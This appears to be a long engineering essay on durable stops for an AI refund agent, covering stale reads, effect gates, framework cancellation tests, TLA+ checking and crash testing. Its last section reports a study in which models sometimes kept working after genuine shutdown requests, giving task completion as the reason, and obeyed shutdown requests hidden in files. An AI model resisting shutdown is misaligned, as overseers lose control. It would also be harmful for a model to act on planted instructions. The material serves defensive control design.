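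### The gap between checking and acting

A check can give the wrong answer because the information is already out of date when the program reads it, or because the information changes between the check and the action.

A linearizable read keeps a recovery path from missing a shutdown that has already been recorded, but a shutdown can still be recorded after the read and before the path acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For the same reason, a process that pauses after its last check can pay a refund when it resumes, even if a shutdown was recorded during the pause.

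If the agent checks once per job and a job takes 15 seconds, it can miss a stop that arrives up to 15 seconds before the payment. Checking immediately before the payment request usually reduces this gap to milliseconds, but only the epoch check inside the payment service eliminates it.

### Why permission needs coordination

A host can act on a stop record as soon as it receives one, but it can't conclude that no stop exists just because it hasn't received one. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the general difference with two tasks for a group of machines.

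In the first task, the machines look for a deadlock, a circle of database transactions, each waiting for the next. Each machine has a record of only some of these waits, so the machines share their records. A machine that finds a complete circle can report a deadlock without checking with the others, because additional waits can't undo the circle.

The other task is garbage collection, which deletes objects that nothing refers to. A machine that finds no reference to an object can't safely delete it until every other machine has reported that it has none either.

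Finding a stop record is like finding a deadlock, and finding no stop record is like finding garbage. Hellerstein and Alvaro call a program *P* monotonic if, for any two sets of input *S* and *T*,

*S* ⊆ *T* implies *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

A program is monotonic if more input can add conclusions but never remove any. The CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity) states that a program can give consistent results across machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Coordination here means messages the program must send no matter how the data is distributed, even if one machine already has all of it.

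For the refund agent, the input is the set of records that host C has received.

| Records received | "Refuse epoch 7" | "Allow epoch 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 7 authorised | No | Yes |
| Epoch 7 authorised, epoch 7 retired | Yes | No |

The extra record adds the conclusion "refuse" and removes the conclusion "allow", so only refusing is monotonic. A stop can spread from host to host in any order and by any route, like the Clearinghouse's death certificates, and each host can refuse work as soon as it receives the stop. The theorem doesn't limit how long the stop takes to spread, so host C might be the last to receive it.

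Refusing stays monotonic only if nobody deletes stop records. Amazon had a similar problem with shopping carts, because two servers that received "add" and "remove" in different orders could disagree about the contents. A common solution is to record removed items in a second set which, like the set of added items, only grows. Epochs handle stops in much the same way. Epoch 7 is retired permanently, and a restart adds a new record that authorises epoch 8.

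Checkout is harder than shopping because the server must know that no more changes are coming. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its changes with the checkout request, and the server waits until it has processed them all. A copy of the agent that knew the number of the latest stop record could likewise wait until its own data had caught up to that record. Kubernetes' developers tried this and found that getting the number was the difficult part.

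### A deleted pod that started again

A *pod* is the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. For some workloads, such as databases, Kubernetes promises that two pods with the same name never run at once. Coleman (2018), in *Use of resourceVersion=0 in reflectors for initial sync breaks pod safety*, described how a restart can break that promise:

1. A pod named pod-0 is running on node 1.
2. During an upgrade, Kubernetes deletes pod-0. Node 1 shuts it down and confirms the deletion.
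3. Kubernetes creates a new pod-0 on node 2, which starts it.
4. The kubelet on node 1, the program that starts and stops pods there, crashes. After restarting, it asks an API server which pods it should run.
5. That API server has lost contact with the rest of the control plane, and its cached list dates from before the deletion.
6. Node 1 starts the old pod-0 while the new one is running on node 2.

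The kubelet did check before starting the pod, but it got out-of-date data because its first request after a restart accepted cached data of any age. Kubernetes had introduced this setting to improve performance. Coleman noted that a client is at risk if it changes something outside Kubernetes, such as the state of a host, without first making a live read or a write.

A quorum read, which needs a majority of the database servers, would have returned the correct list. But in a cluster of 5,000 nodes with 30 pods each, the API server would have to read all 150,000 pods every time a kubelet requested its 30. Coleman expected this to cut the largest practical cluster from 5,000 nodes to about 1,000.

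Since version 1.18, a running component sends the number of the latest version it has received, and the API server doesn't send it anything older. In January 2022 Tyczynski, another Kubernetes developer, wrote in the same thread that one case remained. A component that has just restarted no longer has that number, so it can still receive an old list.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2340* describes a way to get a current answer that uses fewer resources. The API server makes a quorum read that returns only the latest version number, waits for its cache to reach that version, and answers from the cache. In almost a year of beta use, the cache caught up within 110 milliseconds in 99.9% of cases. If it doesn't catch up in time, the API server reads from the database instead.

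This method depends on an accurate signal that the cache is current. A bug in etcd, the database that Kubernetes uses, could send that signal before the last change arrived, so the cache would appear complete while missing one deletion. The Kubernetes project decided that an API server should not start with an etcd version that has the bug. A cached stop record would need a similar safeguard, because the missing change could be the stop.

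Kubernetes' *KEP-3157* (2022) ensures that a component's first read after a restart returns current data. The change is in beta as of version 1.37. *KEP-5647*, another Kubernetes design document, also treats restarts as the difficult case. Controllers will probably need a solution to Coleman's issue before they can fully rely on their caches after restarting, according to the document. Kubernetes (2026) announced that four of its controllers can check how recent their cached data is, and that this protection is on by default from version 1.36.

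### Three safeguards in a network partition

According to *Complete CALM* (2026), earlier versions of the theorem establish that a non-monotonic program needs coordination, but not where. The shop can put it in any of three places. With a linearizable read, the agent coordinates with the stop store before each refund. With a lease, the agent coordinates with the token issuer at each renewal. With a barrier, the stop command coordinates with each resource, so no extra coordination happens until someone orders a stop.

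The choice matters most in a *partition*, when a network fault prevents some machines from reaching others. Suppose either host C or the payment service loses contact with the stop store, the issuer and the operator, while the hosts can still reach the payment service. The payment service checks the leases, and every program fails closed.

| Safeguard | A stop while host C is isolated | A stop while the payment service is isolated | Host C is isolated but nobody has ordered a stop |
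|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizable read before each refund | The read fails, so host C doesn't pay | The agent finds the stop and doesn't pay, but the helper program can | Host C stops at once |
| Lease | Host C can pay until its token expires | Every copy can pay until its token expires | Host C works until its token expires |
| Barrier | The payment service refuses host C | The operator can't install the barrier, so refunds continue without an acknowledgement | Host C keeps working |

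The first row reflects the CAP theorem, under which a system can't both answer every request during a partition and guarantee that its answers are current. *KEP-3157* makes the same tradeoff, so requests for the latest state fail if etcd is unavailable. Coleman considered a read lease as a lower-overhead option for Kubernetes, but it would only limit how far the cache could lag, not guarantee that a read reflected every earlier deletion.

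For refunds, a barrier combined with a short lease works best. The barrier stops refunds within seconds when the operator can reach the payment service, and the lease limits the delay when she can't. Linearizable reads suit recovery-path checks better. Restarts are rare, so the extra reads add little overhead, and a failed read only delays a restart.

A stop store that needs a majority of its servers also can't accept a stop from an operator on the smaller side of a partition. She needs a second way to reach the payment service, ideally over a different network.

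### Effects after cancellation and timeout

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested whether agent frameworks prevent effects after reporting that a run has ended. Each test was a very small program with no language model. It started a tool, cancelled the run or let a deadline pass, and recorded whether the tool's effect still happened. Khan decided what would count as a failure before running the tests.

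A tool can run *async* or on a *worker thread*. An async tool gives control back to the framework whenever it waits, and in Python the framework can cancel it at that point. A worker thread runs separately, and cancelling the run doesn't interrupt the thread.

| Framework | After the caller sees a cancellation | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect from a worker thread, none from an async tool | Late effect |
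| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect from a worker thread | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect from a worker thread, none from an async tool | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect from a worker thread, none from an async tool | No late effect from async tools. Refuses to set a time limit on other tools |
| CrewAI | Late effect | The caller waits past the deadline, and the effect happens before the timeout error arrives |
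| LangGraph.js | Late effect, even from an async tool | Late effect |

LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. LangGraph.js fails even with async tools because JavaScript can't interrupt a task that has already started.

An operator can't tell from the cancel command which kind of tool is running. If the refund agent's payment tool uses a worker thread, all five Python frameworks can report a cancellation and then pay the refund. Khan also found two public bug reports of work that continued after cancellation, one about LangGraph and one about LlamaIndex. The reports show that users run into the problem, but not how often.

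Approval gates had a related fault. In all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, another action in the same step went ahead while the run waited for the answer. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, on tasks chosen to trigger it. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the models mostly made one change at a time, so the fault should be rarer there.

### What Temporal's log prevents

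Khan repeated the tests on Temporal to find out whether durable execution solves these problems, and it solved one of them. After an effect had completed, Khan shut down the worker and forced a new one to replay the whole history. Temporal returned the recorded result and did not repeat the effect.

Cancellation still depended on the tool, because Temporal delivers a cancellation only when the tool sends a *heartbeat*, a regular message that it is still working. A tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped. The same tool without heartbeats completed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. A tool that overran its deadline also completed its effect after Temporal had reported a timeout.

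Temporal is working as documented here, but a shop that adopts durable execution to avoid duplicate refunds still needs an effect check to stop late refunds.

### The order of SoundGate's checks

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each effect may happen. A short piece of code around every tool, 22 lines in Python, sends the gate a request and performs the effect only if the gate allows it. The request identifies the run and the effect, and says whether the effect needs approval. The gate then works through these steps in order:

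1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, record the effect as released and allow it.

Cancellation comes first in the list so that nothing later can override it. Suppose a refund is waiting for approval when the operator cancels the run at noon. The gate drops the held refund, and if a manager approves it at 16:00, the gate refuses because of the cancellation. This closes the late-approval path in the inventory. Each approval must also carry a code made with a secret key, so the agent can't approve its own refund unless it has that key.

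With SoundGate in place, none of the late effects in the table happened. The gate also blocked the unapproved actions in all 1,200 live runs.

SoundGate cancels runs, so a cancellation wouldn't apply to a new process that takes job 4417 under a new run number. The shop could avoid this by using the refund agent's name and epoch, such as `refund-agent/7`, to identify the run. But the gate looks for duplicates only within a run, so it would treat a refund from epoch 7 as new in epoch 8. The payment service would still have to recognise duplicates by job number.

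The gate also leaves a small gap between checking and acting, because it can't stop an effect it has already released. If the gate releases a refund before the stop and the tool sends it afterward, a barrier at the payment service would still reject it.

### A log that must be complete

SoundGate can keep its decisions in a log on disk. It forces each entry to disk before it replies, so a crash can't erase a cancellation or release it has already confirmed. After a restart, it reads the whole log before accepting any requests. In one test, it recovered a log of about 1.7 million entries in 1.7 seconds, or 3.3 seconds when the file was not already in memory.

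A crash can leave the last entry incomplete. SoundGate skips this entry, which is safe because SoundGate hadn't yet replied to the request. If an earlier entry is unreadable, SoundGate does not start, because that entry might be a cancellation and starting without it could release an effect that someone had stopped.

An operator then has to repair the log or truncate it at the point where the damage begins. Truncating it also removes every later cancellation, so the operator should first re-enter all open stops from the stop store.

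SoundGate doesn't save effects that are waiting for approval, so after a crash the tool must resubmit them and the gate holds them again. If a crash occurs after the gate logs a release but before the tool receives the reply, the gate refuses the tool's retry because the log already lists the effect as released. No customer is paid twice, but one may not be paid at all, so someone should compare the log with the bank's ledger after a crash.

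### Leaving tools no other route

If a developer forgets to add SoundGate's code to a tool, the tool can act without going through the gate. Khan therefore used two Linux features to block network routes that bypass the gate. One puts the tool in an isolated network where it can reach only the gate. The other makes the operating system refuse any connection from the tool to an address other than the gate's.

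Khan ran all five Python frameworks in the isolated network. SoundGate worked as before, and when a tool without the gate's code tried to connect to an outside address, Linux blocked the connection. If someone forgets to add the gate to a tool, it now produces an error the first time it is used instead of paying refunds unnoticed.

These restrictions also prevent a tool from contacting the payment service after the gate has approved a refund. Khan's tests used harmless local effects, so this didn't matter. In the shop, something on the gate's side would have to send the approved payment.

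A tool can also act without a network, for example by writing to a file that another program reads. Khan tested three such routes: a file, shared memory and a local connection between programs. All three worked until Khan blocked them with a stricter set of Linux permissions.

### Objections to a single gate

A gate that every effect must pass is a single point of failure, so Khan runs three copies that agree on each decision by majority. When Khan killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an effect that the first had already released. Reaching agreement adds delay, but with a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between machines, a typical decision took 21.5 milliseconds, which is short compared with a call to a language model. All three copies ran on one computer and Khan reports only one such failure, so the test shows that the method can work but gives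 little evidence of how reliable it is. For refunds, a check inside the payment service avoids adding another point of failure, because refunds already depend on that service.

Failing closed can also block legitimate work. If SoundGate is down, the agent can still read complaints and call the language model, but it can't pay anyone. For refunds, a short outage is better than an unwanted payment. Khan tested normal operation by running 20 customer-service tasks with the gate set to approve every change. It allowed all 20 changes the agent made and added about a millisecond to each. Another program can reject any effect that has waited too long for approval, so that a missing manager doesn't leave it on hold indefinitely.

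The most serious objection to SoundGate is that it assumes complete mediation, meaning that every effect passes through the gate. Formal checks cover the gate's decisions but don't prove this assumption. Khan accepts this and states the guarantee only for effects that reach the gate. A code scanner can find some tools that lack the gate's wrapper, but it misses tools that the code selects at runtime. The network restrictions are stronger, but they work only on Linux and someone has to apply them to every tool.

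A tool can escape a framework's cancellation because the cancellation never reaches the tool's thread. The gate still applies because its code is inside the tool, so the same thread has to run it before it can pay.

The shop can reduce its reliance on that code by giving the payment credential only to the gate. A tool that a developer forgot to wrap might still reach the payment service, but it would have no token. The operator would have to revoke any older tokens first, including the copy in the helper program on host A.

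## Testing that a stop survives recovery

To test a stop, the shop needs statements precise enough to be proved false by a single log entry. *Temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, can express each of the two guarantees in one line.

### The guarantees as formulas

The effect guarantee for an epoch *e* is

□(acknowledged(*e*) → □ ¬accepted(*e*))

and the restart guarantee is

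□(acknowledged(*e*) → (¬started W restarted)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ *p* | *p* is true now and at every later moment |
| ¬*p* | *p* is not true |
| *p* → *q* | If *p* is true, *q* is true |
| *p* W *q* | *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does |
| acknowledged(*e*) | The operator receives confirmation that the stop of epoch *e* is complete |
| accepted(*e*) | A protected resource accepts an effect under epoch *e* |
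| started | Work starts in the stopped scope |
| restarted | The stop store records an authorised restart |

The effect formula means that after the operator receives the acknowledgement, no resource ever accepts an effect under the stopped epoch, even after a restart. A refund that the payment service accepts under epoch 7 at 14:03 violates the formula, even if the agent has been running legitimately in epoch 8 since 14:00.

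The restart formula means that after the acknowledgement, no work starts until someone records a restart. The operator W is called "weak until". Ordinary "until" would also require the restart to happen eventually, so permanently retiring the agent would violate the guarantee.

"Started" needs a careful definition because a supervisor could read the stop record just before the stop, pause, and launch the agent after the acknowledgement. To address this, the supervisor can add a start entry to the stop store in the same transaction that reads the record. The store then either records the start before the stop or refuses it. The supervisor also periodically compares the record with the running processes, so it will find and kill any process that has a valid start entry but launches after the stop.

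One bad log entry disproves a formula, but no log can prove one, because the next entry might be a violation. Both formulas also hold for a useless system that never acknowledges a stop. The shop therefore needs a third requirement,

□(ordered(*e*) → ◇ acknowledged(*e*)),

where ◇ means "now or at some later moment". This can hold only if the payment service eventually becomes reachable, since the stop command must withhold its acknowledgement until then. A test can't wait forever, so in practice it sets a deadline, such as ten seconds with the network working.

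### Why a missing process proves little

Checking that the process has gone is not enough to test a stop. If the operator checks host A in the tenth of a second between the kill and systemd's restart, she finds no process. The proxy can also deliver a refund when no part of the agent is running.

Better evidence comes from an independent log that the resource writes as it accepts each effect. In the framework tests, Khan placed each log entry exactly where the tool's action became irrevocable, so every test had a yes-or-no result. For the refund agent, the independent log is the payment service's, which also contains the barrier. Any refund accepted under epoch 7 after the barrier is a failure.

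Checking only the final state can also miss a failure. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, tested Kubernetes controllers, programs that keep adjusting a cluster to match its desired state. One controller wrongly deleted the proxy in front of a database and later recreated it. The cluster ended in the correct state, but users had lost access in between. The researchers caught the bug because the log contained two creations and a deletion instead of the single creation in a normal run. Similarly, if a refund agent restarted, paid one customer and shut down again, the only unusual trace would be an entry in the payment log.

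The payment log isn't enough to test the restart guarantee, because a restarted agent might never get a refund accepted. The tester also needs the queue's record of who took each job and the model provider's record of calls.

### A matrix for the refund agent

The matrix below pairs each of the ten recovery paths in the shop's inventory with each of six faults, which gives 60 tests. The tester needs only 16 scripts to run them all, ten to trigger the paths and six to cause the faults.

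In the two crash columns, the stop command crashes, and then the tester triggers the path. In the other columns, the operator has already received an acknowledgement. "Partition" means the path can't reach the stop store, and "stale read" means it reaches a replica that hasn't yet received the stop. "Down" means the path starts no work and the payment service accepts nothing from it. The cells in the last two columns describe what the backup brings back or what arrives late, and the agent must stay down in all of those tests too.

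| Recovery path | Crash before writing the record | Crash after writing, before acknowledging | Partition | Stale read | Restored backup | Delayed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd restarts the process | May run | Down (test 1) | Down | Down | Host A's disk without the mask | A start command from 11:59 |
| Kubernetes replaces a copy | May run | Down | Down | Down (test 2) | A replica count of three | A scale-up request from 11:59 |
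| Deployment tool applies Git | May run | Down | Down | Down | A repository from before the stop | A deployment from 11:59 |
| Queue redelivers a job | May run | Down | Down | Down | Paid refunds, pending again | Job 4417 at 12:00:20 |
| Checkpoint resumes | May run | Down | Down | Down | The €40 refund, unpaid again | A second copy of a resume request |
| Durable execution replays | May run | Down | Down | Down | A log that ends at 02:00 | The result of a step from 11:59 |
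| Restore script starts the agent | May run | Down | Down | Down | An old copy of the stop store | A restore job from 11:59 |
| Manager approves a refund | May run | Down | Down | Down | An approval request, open again | Her approval at 16:00 |
| Scheduled batch falls due | May run | Down | Down | Down | A batch that someone had cancelled | A batch due at 14:00 |
| Failed call retries | May run | Down | Down | Down | A finished call, listed as failed | A payment request at 12:05 (test 3) |

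The tests should replace the language model with a script that tries to pay every refund it finds. A real model might decline a refund by chance, and a broken stop would then appear to work.

**Test 1** checks recovery through systemd when the stop command crashes after writing its record. The stop command writes the record for epoch 7 and syncs it. The tester kills the command before it installs the barrier or reports to the operator, then reboots host A. When host A comes back, systemd must find the record and leave the agent down. The operator must not see an acknowledgement.

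The payment service may still accept refunds from hosts B and C, because it has no barrier yet. That doesn't violate either formula, since both apply only after an acknowledgement. The supervisors on B and C should still find the record at their next comparison and kill their copies. When the operator repeats the order, the command must retire epoch 7 again, not epoch 8, then install the barrier and acknowledge. From then on, any acceptance under epoch 7 is a failure.

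**Test 2** makes a replacement Kubernetes pod perform a stale read. The stop store has three replicas, and the tester cuts one off from the other two. The operator stops the agent and receives an acknowledgement. The tester then deletes one of the agent's pods, so that Kubernetes creates another, and directs the new pod's request to the outdated replica.

The agent's start-up code requests a linearizable read, which the outdated replica can't provide alone. The request must fail or time out, and the agent must exit without taking a job. Kubernetes will probably keep restarting the pod, which is acceptable as long as the agent exits each time. The tester should also send the outdated replica an ordinary read and confirm that it still lists the agent as running. Without this check, the replica may have caught up unnoticed, and the test wouldn't have covered a stale read.

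**Test 3** delays a payment request until after the stop. At 11:59:59, host A sends an €80 refund under epoch 7 with a token valid until 12:40, and a test proxy holds the request. The operator orders the stop, receives an acknowledgement at 12:00:04, and kills every copy of the agent. At 12:05 the proxy releases the request.

The payment log must contain the barrier, followed by a refusal that gives the old epoch as the reason. The test uses a long-lived token because a refusal for an expired token wouldn't show whether the barrier works. In a variation, the proxy releases the request at 12:00:03, before the barrier is in place. The payment service may accept the request, but the operator must be able to see the refund in the log.

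### A positive control

Every test that expects no refunds would pass if the payment service were disconnected from the network, so the tester also needs cases in which the agent must work. Each trigger has to start the agent before the stop. Otherwise, a later result of "down" may mean only that the trigger is broken.

After the stop, a manager records an authorised restart at 14:00. The issuer must then sign tokens for epoch 8, the agent must start, and the payment service must accept exactly one refund for a new test job. The tester then re-sends the old stop for epoch 7, which must not affect the agent.

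Khan included similar controls for SoundGate. The gate had to release a legitimate, approved effect. It also had to release an effect whose name another run had already used, but refuse a repeat within the same run.

### Checking the design with TLA+

The matrix runs each event at a time the tester picked, but some failures happen only when events occur in an order that nobody thinks to try. *Model checking* searches for these failures. In TLA+, an engineer describes a system by its possible starting states and the steps it can take. A program called TLC then follows every possible order of steps, and if a condition fails, it prints the steps that led there.

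A small model of the refund agent might have four steps: host C checks the record, the store saves the stop, the stop command acknowledges it, and host C pays. TLC would find that the steps can happen in that order, so host C can pay after the acknowledgement. If the model also requires a barrier to be in place before the acknowledgement, this failure is no longer possible.

Khan modelled SoundGate's decisions this way and ran complete searches for three sizes of system.

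| Runs | Effects per run | Distinct states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 = 27² |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 = 93³ |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 = 93⁴ |

The totals are powers because a run's state doesn't depend on any other run. A run with three effects has 93 states under the gate's rules. While the run is active, each effect can be new, held, released or rejected, which gives 4³ = 64 states. A cancelled run has no held effects, which leaves 3³ = 27. A closed run keeps no details of its effects and has two states, depending on whether someone had cancelled it.

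The largest search took about 29 minutes and found no violation. A fifth run would bring the total to almost seven billion states, which is why model checkers work on small systems. Khan then used a proof tool to show that the same rules hold for any number of runs and effects.

TLC checks a model, not the program, so a programmer can still implement a correct design incorrectly. To compare the two, Khan tried all 20 possible operations on the deployed code in each of the smallest system's 729 states. The code and the model agreed on all 14,580 results, and on 12 million random operations in a larger system.

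### Two bugs that the process found

SoundGate had bugs that its ordinary tests missed. Random sequences of operations exposed one that could release an effect twice. Suppose a refund is waiting for approval, and the agent submits it again but marks it as needing no approval. SoundGate would release the second request and leave the original waiting. If a manager then approved the original, the customer would get a second refund.

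Model checking found the other bug. If someone rejected an effect that SoundGate had already released, the gate recorded the effect as both released and rejected. A separate proof tool flagged the same step. Khan fixed both bugs and added regression tests. Elsewhere, Khan describes the two bugs differently, as a mix-up between runs that reuse a name and an ordering error in clean-up, so it isn't clear how many there were.

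### Deleting a check on purpose

A test suite that always passes might be checking nothing. *Mutation testing* measures this by adding deliberate faults to the program and counting how many make a test fail.

Khan put five faults into SoundGate, such as swapping "release" and "reject" or weakening the check for cancelled runs. The exhaustive comparison with the model caught four. The fifth had an effect only if an approval and a cancellation arrived at the same moment, so no test that ran one operation at a time could catch it. Loom, which tries every possible order in which parallel threads can run, caught it.

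The shop can do the same by deleting its stop checks one at a time. If no test fails after a deletion, the suite doesn't exercise that check. If the tester deletes systemd's check and reruns the systemd tests, the agent restarts but the barrier refuses its refunds. A test that reads only the payment log therefore still passes, but one that also reads the queue's record correctly fails. If the tester removes the epoch comparison at the payment service, most of the tests in the matrix still pass because the path checks keep the agent down, but test 3 must fail.

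### What an unclean kill leaves intact

Khan also killed SoundGate with SIGKILL mid-run and restarted it from its log. While the gate was down, the code around each tool refused to act. After the restart, the gate still blocked the effects of a cancelled run and a repeat of an effect it had released before the kill, and it accepted new work.

This is good evidence that SoundGate reads its log correctly after a restart, but weaker evidence that the log would survive a power cut. SIGKILL ends a process but leaves the operating system running, which still writes the data in its memory to disk. A version of SoundGate that never called `fsync` could therefore pass the same test. A power-cut test has to discard the data that the program had not yet forced to disk.

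### Crash testing the stop record

*All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) introduced ALICE, a tool that simulates this kind of loss. ALICE records every request a program makes to the file system and works out which changes could be on disk after a crash. Even two unsynced writes to different files allow four outcomes, since either one, both or neither may have reached the disk. ALICE builds each possible disk state, starts the program on it, and runs a checker that the tester wrote.

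In one example, the program stores a value and then prints "Done". The checker requires the value to exist only if the crash came after "Done" appeared. A test of the stop command can use the operator's acknowledgement in the same way. The stop record must exist if the crash came after the acknowledgement, but may be missing if the crash came earlier.

Pillai and colleagues found 60 weaknesses in eleven widely used systems, including databases and the version-control program Git. About half could cause failures on the Linux file systems of the time. Seven of the systems could lose data that users would expect to be safe, often because the program hadn't synced a directory.

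A stop command could easily make that mistake. Programs often replace a file by writing a temporary file, syncing it, and renaming it over the old one. The rename changes the directory, so the program has to sync the directory as well. If the stop command acknowledges the stop before that second sync, a power cut can bring back the old file, in which epoch 7 is still authorised.

RocksDB, a widely used storage engine, had a bug like this, in which a rare code path renamed an important file but skipped the directory sync. *Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) describes the bug and presents Pathfinder, a successor to ALICE. Because the number of possible outcomes can double with every unsynced write, Pathfinder groups similar updates and tests one example from each group. It found 18 bugs, seven of them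 new, in eight systems. On large databases, it found four times as many bugs as ALICE in two hours. The grouping is a rule of thumb, so Pathfinder can miss a bug that affects only one member of a group.

Even a correct program can lose its stop record if the file system has a bug. CrashMonkey tests for such bugs by simulating a power cut after each sync and checking that all synced data is still there. A companion tool, ACE, generates the short sequences of file operations that CrashMonkey tests. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) bases this approach on a study of 26 bugs that users had reported in Linux file systems. All 26 involved a crash right after a sync, and 24 needed at most three main operations.

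The two tools reproduced 24 of the 26 bugs and found ten new ones in Linux file systems, plus one that lost data in FSCQ, a file system whose developers had formally verified it. The tools don't simulate crashes in the middle of an operation, and ACE doesn't generate the long sequences that some bugs need. The shop doesn't have to test Linux, but the bugs they found are a good reason to keep the stop record on more than one machine.

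### Deterministic simulation

Many of the failures in the matrix depend on timing, so a test may fail once and then pass a hundred times. *Deterministic simulation* makes such failures repeatable. The tester runs the agent, the queue and the stop store inside one program, which also simulates the clock, the network and the disks. One number, the seed, determines every delay and crash, so running the program again with the same seed reproduces a failure exactly.

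Because the simulated clock can also skip ahead, a test of the replica that returns on day 12 with a deleted refund would take seconds. The tester could try thousands of different outages overnight.

A simulation tests only some of the possible timings. Loom can test them all for SoundGate because the program is small and only two threads compete for its data. For larger programs, Khan would choose a random search. *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (Wang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) points out that tools for controlling the order of events have no information about which orders matter to a storage system, so they work best on short runs. The shop can help by directing the search at the moments around a stop.

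The simulated payment service is only as accurate as the shop's understanding of the real one. If the real service retries failed requests in an undocumented way, the simulation won't include those retries.

### Stale and interrupted states in Kubernetes

Sieve, a tool built by Sun and colleagues, tests Kubernetes controllers without changing the controllers' own code. It records a normal run, then repeats it with one of three disturbances.

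| Disturbance | What Sieve does | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted state | Crashes the controller between two updates | The stop command crashes before it installs the barrier |
| Stale state | Connects the controller to a server with old data | Host C finds the agent still listed as running |
| Unobserved state | Hides a change until a later one has cancelled it | Host C is offline from the stop at noon until after the restart at 14:00 |

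The third case is easy to overlook because the agent is running legitimately when host C reconnects, so checking a yes-or-no stop flag would reveal no problem. Host C must detect that the epoch has changed from 7 to 8 and that its own unfinished work belongs to epoch 7.

Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers. Stale states caused 19, interrupted states 11 and unobserved states 7. The other nine, which Sieve found incidentally, could also occur in normal runs. Developers had confirmed 35 of the bugs and fixed 22 by the time the paper appeared. Eight of the 227 failures Sieve reported were false alarms.

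In one case, a controller for the MongoDB database had shut down a cluster on request, and a user then created a new cluster with the same name. Sieve connected the controller to a server whose data still contained the old shutdown request. The controller deleted the new cluster and its data because it compared names instead of unique identifiers. In the same way, an old stop for epoch 7 could shut down the agent in epoch 8 if the stop named only the agent and not the epoch.

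Random crashes would probably not have found some of these bugs. One occurred only if the controller crashed within a window of about 0.7 milliseconds in a test that lasted about 440 seconds. A single crash at a random moment would hit that window about once in 630,000 runs. Sieve hit it every time because it waits for a particular update and crashes the controller immediately afterwards. The shop's tests should likewise kill the stop command after a particular write, not after a set number of seconds.

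The results also support checking a log of events. Comparing final states revealed 28 of the 46 bugs, and counting creations and deletions during the run revealed 17 more. Searching the controllers' logs for errors revealed only five.

Sieve finds bugs by comparing a disturbed run with a normal one. If a controller restarts stopped work in every normal run, the two runs usually don't differ, so Sieve has nothing to report. The shop therefore also needs the two formulas, which define what must not happen even in a normal run.

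Later work has pursued both testing and formal verification. *Acto* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Kubernetes operators, which are controllers that manage a particular application, bring it to the state a user asks for. It found 56 new bugs in eleven operators. *Anvil* (2024) describes a way to write controllers together with a proof that they eventually reach the desired state and stay there, and applies it to three working controllers. Sun (2025) argues in a dissertation on both approaches that testing remains necessary until verified replacements exist, and that it can also catch bugs where verified and unverified software interact.

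Anvil's proof doesn't cover the operator's stop. If the desired state still specifies three copies of the refund agent after the operator stops them, a controller proved correct will bring back all three.

### Paths that have no row

The matrix and the TLA+ model cover only the recovery paths that someone wrote down. One way to look for missing paths is to stop the agent in a full copy of the shop's systems and leave everything else running for a month, including backups, deployments and scheduled jobs. Any start or refund in that month comes from a path that ignores the stop. But the copy contains only what someone remembered to install, so it won't include a script on an engineer's laptop that resubmits stuck jobs.

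The matrix tests one fault at a time, but faults can coincide. A power cut, for example, might cause both a crash and a partition. Six faults form 15 pairs, so testing every pair on all ten paths would add 150 tests. The shop could start with pairs of faults that share a cause.

Outside companies are harder to include in these tests, since few payment services will let a customer crash their servers. If the payment provider has a test environment, the shop can test the barrier there, but that environment may not behave like the live service during a failure.

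### Whether a model stops when asked

A different kind of test measures whether an AI model obeys a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request at various points in recordings of agents at work and asked a model to respond. The model could check whether the request came from its operator. The study covered 63,000 responses from seven models on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and in recorded sessions with software developers.

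Models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often giving finishing the task as their reason.

ShutdownMod tests a decision within one conversation. It doesn't restart the process after the model agrees to stop, so systemd could restart a model with a perfect score a tenth of a second later. A durable stop must also hold when the model refuses every request to stop, so the matrix uses a script that never stops on its own.

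The model's compliance still matters for a tidy shutdown, in which the agent finishes or hands over its current job. But a stop that relies on the model can also be forged. In a separate test without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen, which had ignored more genuine requests than any other model on Terminal-Bench 2, ignored all 32. A customer could try this on the refund agent by putting a shutdown request in a complaint, whereas only an authorised operator can write to the stop store.
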